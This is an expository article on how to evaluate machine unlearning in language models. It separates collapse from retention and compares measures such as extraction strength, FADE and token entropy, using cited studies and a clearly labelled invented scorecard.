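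The three collapsed models in the relearning test gained at most 1.2 points, and their general accuracy stayed below 30%. They could no longer answer questions on any subject, so their failure on virus questions doesn't show what they had retained. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore use the shift on generic text to distinguish apparent resistance from collapse.

They also report that larger shifts on the forget set were associated with more recovery across the 11 models they retrained (rank correlation 0.65). Much of this correlation comes from the no-op models, which had forgotten nothing and so had nothing to recover. Among the five methods that changed the model without breaking it, the rank correlation is about −0.3.

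A collapsed model can recover with further training. On Zephyr, gradient ascent and gradient difference produced models with identical scores on hazardous and adjacent questions, and both had a general accuracy of about 26%. After the same further training, the gradient ascent model gained 16.5 points on WMDP, while the gradient difference model gained 0.3. Most likely, the training repaired the gradient ascent model's general ability to answer questions, which made some of its retained knowledge usable again. The gradient difference model may have lost that knowledge, or it may have needed more repair.

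## An evaluation that reports each failure separately

A low score from a broken model leaves open what it retains, so an evaluation has to examine coherence and retention separately. A sensible order is:

1. Put every test question to the original model and, where possible, to a retrained reference.
2. Check that the unlearned model's replies are coherent on forget, adjacent and unrelated questions.
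3. Look for each fact with varied questions and with answer probabilities.
4. Train the unlearned model and its controls briefly, then repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Report the results side by side, without averaging them.

### What the model should still know

If the original model couldn't answer a question, the unlearned model's failure to answer it isn't evidence of forgetting. Peleg and colleagues therefore used a judge model to record which questions the original model could answer. They then compared the probability of each answer before and after unlearning, separately for the questions the original model could and couldn't answer.

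The retrained reference shows which answers a model should still give after unlearning, because retained texts often support facts in the forget set too. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in the MUSE benchmark. Their tool, LUCID, turns the forget set and the retain set into lists of short facts, such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts School". It deletes every forget fact that also appears in the retain list, then uses a language model to write roughly four questions on each remaining fact.

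Roughly a third of the forget facts were also in the retain set (7,851 of 24,763 for the news articles and 13,869 of 41,123 for the books). MUSE's questions covered 2,922 of the book facts, and removing this overlap left only 473 of them. Most of the book facts MUSE tested were therefore ones the model didn't need to forget.

The overlap makes unlearning look worse than it is. A model unlearned with NPO gave the full reference answer to 13,315 of 126,224 questions (10.5%) with all the news facts included, but to 3,780 of 69,609 (5.4%) without the overlapping facts. Jiang and colleagues write that the overlap may lead evaluators to overestimate unlearning, but by these figures evaluators would underestimate it, since more correct answers to forget questions look like less forgetting.

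LUCID is only a rough filter. It misses overlapping facts that are worded differently in the two sets, and in a manual check only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. It also doesn't account for what the model learned before it was trained on either set. A retrained reference avoids all these problems.

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, calculate the cost of suppressing such an answer anyway. If the reference gives a group of answers the probability $\rho$, and unlearning forces that probability down to $\alpha$ or less, then

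$$\mathrm{TV} \ge \rho - \alpha$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any group of answers. Suppose a retained interview mentions Jorunn Vik's childhood in Bergen, so that the reference names Bergen with probability 0.30. A method that pushes this below 0.01 ends up at least 0.29 away from the reference. By the same reasoning, a refusal is the correct target only if the reference would refuse too.

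### Why coherence comes first

*LACUNA* (2026) cites a definition of success that requires the reply to a forget question to differ as much as possible from the original answer, so gibberish fully satisfies it.

Suppose a model gives incoherent replies to 96 of 100 forget questions, and one of the other four replies contains the fact. The measured leak rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 97%, because we don't know how many of the 96 incoherent replies would have contained the fact if the model could still write coherently. Leaving out the incoherent replies doesn't solve the problem, because the four that remain may not be typical.

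An incoherent reply should therefore count as "not determined" unless it still contains the fact, as "HinaAmeen" does, in which case it counts as "retained". When the result is "not determined", the evaluation should go on to measure answer probabilities and train the model further, since either may show whether the model retained the fact.

Several tools can check coherence automatically. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software package for testing unlearning methods, applies a gibberish classifier to replies to forget questions. It then merges the result with the model's general utility, so the combined score does not show where the damage is.

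Repetition is easier to measure. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, use normalized token entropy. If $f(w)$ is the share of a reply made up of token $w$, and the reply has $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{-\sum_w f(w)\log_2 f(w)}{\log_2 n}$$

Five repetitions of "always" score 0, and five different words score 1. Zare Zade and colleagues made a model forget a group of real people, then also asked it about comparable people it should still know:

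| Method | Entropy, forget questions | Entropy, comparable people | Word overlap with correct answers, comparable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with retain matching | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Training on "I don't know", with retain training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Attention smoothing with retain matching | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

After gradient ascent, the replies broke down completely on the forget questions but much less on the others, so an average over both sets would have obscured that the failure was largely limited to one topic. Entropy detects loops well but little else. The model trained on "I don't know" got a perfect entropy score of 1, although it had evidently stopped answering questions about anyone, and a random jumble of different words would get the same score.

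A language model can judge the remaining cases if people check a sample of its judgments. The check is needed because some language models agree with people far more often than others do.

Zare Zade and colleagues also define forgetting and fluency separately for the tokens of a single answer. GPT-4o marks each token as factual, such as "Bergen", or as a function token, such as "was". For a factual token $y_t$, forgetting requires

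$$p_{\text{new}}(y_t) \le \epsilon$$

and for a function token, fluency requires

$$-\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t) \le -\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t) + \delta$$

If $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.5$, a model passes both tests when unlearning lowers the probability of "Bergen" from 0.97 to 0.02 and that of "was" from 0.95 to 0.90, because 0.02 is below $\epsilon$ and the loss on "was" rises by only 0.05, which is below $\delta$. If the probability of "was" instead falls to 0.001, its loss rises by 6.9 and the model fails the fluency test, no matter how low the probability of "Bergen" is.

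They used this distinction to explain their own method, attention smoothing. In the attention part of each layer, a token draws more information from some earlier tokens than from others. Attention smoothing divides the scores that determine these amounts by a temperature above 1, which makes the amounts more even. It then trains the model to imitate this smoothed copy of itself on the forget set. As the temperature rises, the loss grows much faster on factual tokens than on function tokens. Above about 4, the copy almost always writes gibberish, and the researchers chose 2.3 for TOFU.

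The two criteria test the model with the correct preceding tokens as input, so a model could pass both and still fall into a loop when it generates text on its own. A fixed $\epsilon$ also doesn't account for the probability the retrained reference would assign, which is a better threshold when a retrained reference is available.

### Choosing measures of the fact

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of retained facts on models whose knowledge they controlled, to find out which measures are trustworthy. They trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Half learned the facts about 20 TOFU authors from questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. The others trained on similar material without those facts, such as false answers or biographies of celebrities.

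The first column of scores below is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen model without it, so 0.5 is chance. The other two columns come from unlearned models that the measure had rated successful. A measure loses points if its rating of an unlearned model worsens after four-bit rounding, or if the model regains the facts faster than a retrained reference does.

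| Measure | Detects the knowledge | Stable after rounding | Stable after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The relearning column compares gains in the measure after one pass through the forget set:

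$$\frac{\text{gain of the retrained reference}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}$$

with a maximum of 1. If the reference gains 10 points and the unlearned model 40, the result is 0.25. The reference serves as the control here.

Extraction strength performed best overall. It is one minus the share of the answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. A model that generates "Jorunn Vik was born in Bergen" from the question alone scores 1. But a model that needs the first five words and then supplies "Bergen" scores only 1/6, even though it has revealed the whole fact. An evaluator should therefore also check the factual token itself.

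The comparison provides little evidence about broken models. All 60 models in the first test had gone through ordinary training, and Dorna and colleagues excluded from the other two tests any unlearned model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. The ranking can therefore guide step 3 only after a model has passed step 2.

### Comparing whole distributions with FADE

Every measure in that table looks at particular answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, instead compare everything the two models might say. Their measure, FADE, draws 100 replies to each question from the retrained reference, with probabilities $p_r$, and 100 from the unlearned model, with probabilities $p_u$:

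$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(y)}{p_u(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(y)}{p_r(y)}\right]$$

The first term is large if the unlearned model gives almost no probability to replies that the reference would give, and the second is large if it writes things that the reference never would.

As a baseline, Cho and colleagues measured FADE between three reference models trained with different random seeds. None of the five unlearning methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B came close to this baseline. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, the distance grew as unlearning went on.

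One TOFU question is about the profession of an author's father. The three references gave the reply "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 0.30, 0.06 and 0.002. The NPO model gave it about $10^{-11}$. The gradient ascent model repeated the word "narratives". The DPO model's most likely reply was a refusal that the reference would almost never produce.

FADE increases far more when a model collapses than when it retains a fact. If the unlearned model still assigns "Bergen" a probability of 0.97, the reference assigns it 0.05, and all other answers are grouped together, FADE is about 6. In the example of the father's profession, the gradient ascent model's log-probability for a normal reply was around −1,800, which would add well over a thousand to FADE. A model that has forgotten nothing can therefore score much better than one that has collapsed. Reporting FADE's two terms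 separately, beside the coherence results, would make the score easier to interpret.

### When the reference is missing or not unique

Without a retrained reference, an evaluation can still show that a model has retained a fact. But if every test fails to recover the fact, the evaluator can report only that these tests did not find it.

Even a developer who can afford to retrain faces another problem. Developers train language models in stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that the order of the stages affects what unlearning does. The paper proves this for gradient ascent on linear regression. Two models trained on the same data in a different order end up with slightly different weights, and each unlearning step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. If that part starts at 0.01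 and grows by 10% per step, it reaches 1.17 after 50 steps.

The two models therefore can't both stay close to one reference. Giving each order its own reference would help only briefly, because the references stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep moving apart.

Yu and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models on four datasets in sequence, one of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They tried that dataset in each of the four positions, then tried to make the models unlearn it. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Unlearning also changed accuracy on school mathematics, by amounts that differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

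The proof covers gradient ascent without a retain term, and the experiments tested only methods that train on the forget set alone. Methods that also use retain data may do better. An evaluator can train several reference models with different seeds and, if the training stages could have come in another order, with different orders. No one can reasonably ask for a closer match than a result within the range of these models. In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the forget set in the last stage, so results on them may not apply to facts that a model learned earlier.

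### An invented scorecard

The figures below are invented. They compare four models, after attempts to remove 1,000 facts, with a retrained reference model. The unchanged model behaves exactly like the original.

| Result | Retrained reference | Unchanged | Collapsed | Suppressed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies, forget questions | 98% | 98% | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Coherent replies, adjacent questions | 98% | 98% | 5% | 97% | 98% |
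| Coherent replies, unrelated questions | 99% | 99% | 8% | 98% | 99% |
| Correct answers, adjacent questions | 80% | 81% | 2% | 78% | 79% |
| Gives the fact, original wording | 6% | 94% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Gives the fact, any of ten wordings | 15% | 97% | 0% | 58% | 16% |
| Ranks the true answer first of four | 31% | 96% | 26% | 74% | 32% |
| The same, after training on unrelated text | 33% | 96% | 27% | 90% | 34% |
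| **Verdict** | – | Retained | Not determined | Suppressed | No sign of retention |

The collapsed model has the lowest figures in all four rows about the fact, but its replies are still incoherent after the further training, so we can't judge from them what it knows. If that training had made its replies coherent and raised the last figure to 70%, the verdict would change to "retained".

The suppressed model looks better than the reference on the original wording. After further training, however, it leads the reference by 57 points, compared with 63 for the unchanged model, so it retains about 90% of the knowledge. The successful model leads by one point. With 1,000 questions, chance could shift that figure by about four points, so the successful model might still retain up to 8% of the knowledge.

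A single average would have hidden most of this. If the score were the average of the share of original questions that do not reveal the fact and the accuracy on adjacent questions, the suppressed model would score highest, at 87.5, even though it kept nearly everything. The successful model would score 86.5, the collapsed one 51 and the unchanged one 43.5.

Published rankings can be just as fragile. When Dorna and colleagues combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility, gradient difference came last of eight methods, with 0.009 out of 1. When they left out privacy, it came first, with 0.87. Its forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained reference, and this overshoot lowered its combined score when privacy was included but raised it when privacy was left out.

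### The verdict depends on the purpose

For a privacy request, the model should match the reference both in what can be extracted from it and in how it responds. The suppressed model fails because someone can still extract the personal details. Conspicuous gibberish is also a failure, because it can reveal what the developer removed. Cho and colleagues show this with image generators. When asked for Van Gogh's style, models that had never been trained on it drew pictures in a consistent but wrong style. Two unlearned models drew pictures with no particular style, so an observer could tell what they were meant to forget. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. Zare Zade and colleagues make the same point about gibberish in text, and add that the forgotten information may still be extractable.

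Copyright claims often concern the wording of a text, so a model may pass a test based on them even if it retains the text's content. On MUSE's news articles, one version of attention smoothing scored 8 for reproducing passages, against 20 for the retrained reference and 58 for the original model. On questions about the articles' content, it scored 48, against 33 for the reference and 64 for the original. This is a good result if the aim was to stop the model from copying articles, but the model retains too much if the aim was to remove what it learned from them.

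*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that, for hazardous knowledge, the forget set often only partly represents the capability that the developer wants to remove. The test questions should therefore come from other sources. A model may also fall below the reference here without harm, and gibberish is tolerable if it appears only on the dangerous material. How much relearning matters depends on who has the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a model in which the knowledge is only suppressed would be unsafe to release. A company that runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers train it might accept suppression as one safeguard among several.

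To correct an error, the model must give the new answer however the question is worded, without changing its answers about related facts. It doesn't have to lose the old claim. A doctor who asks about a retracted study is better served by a model that can describe the study and report its retraction than by one that has no information about it.
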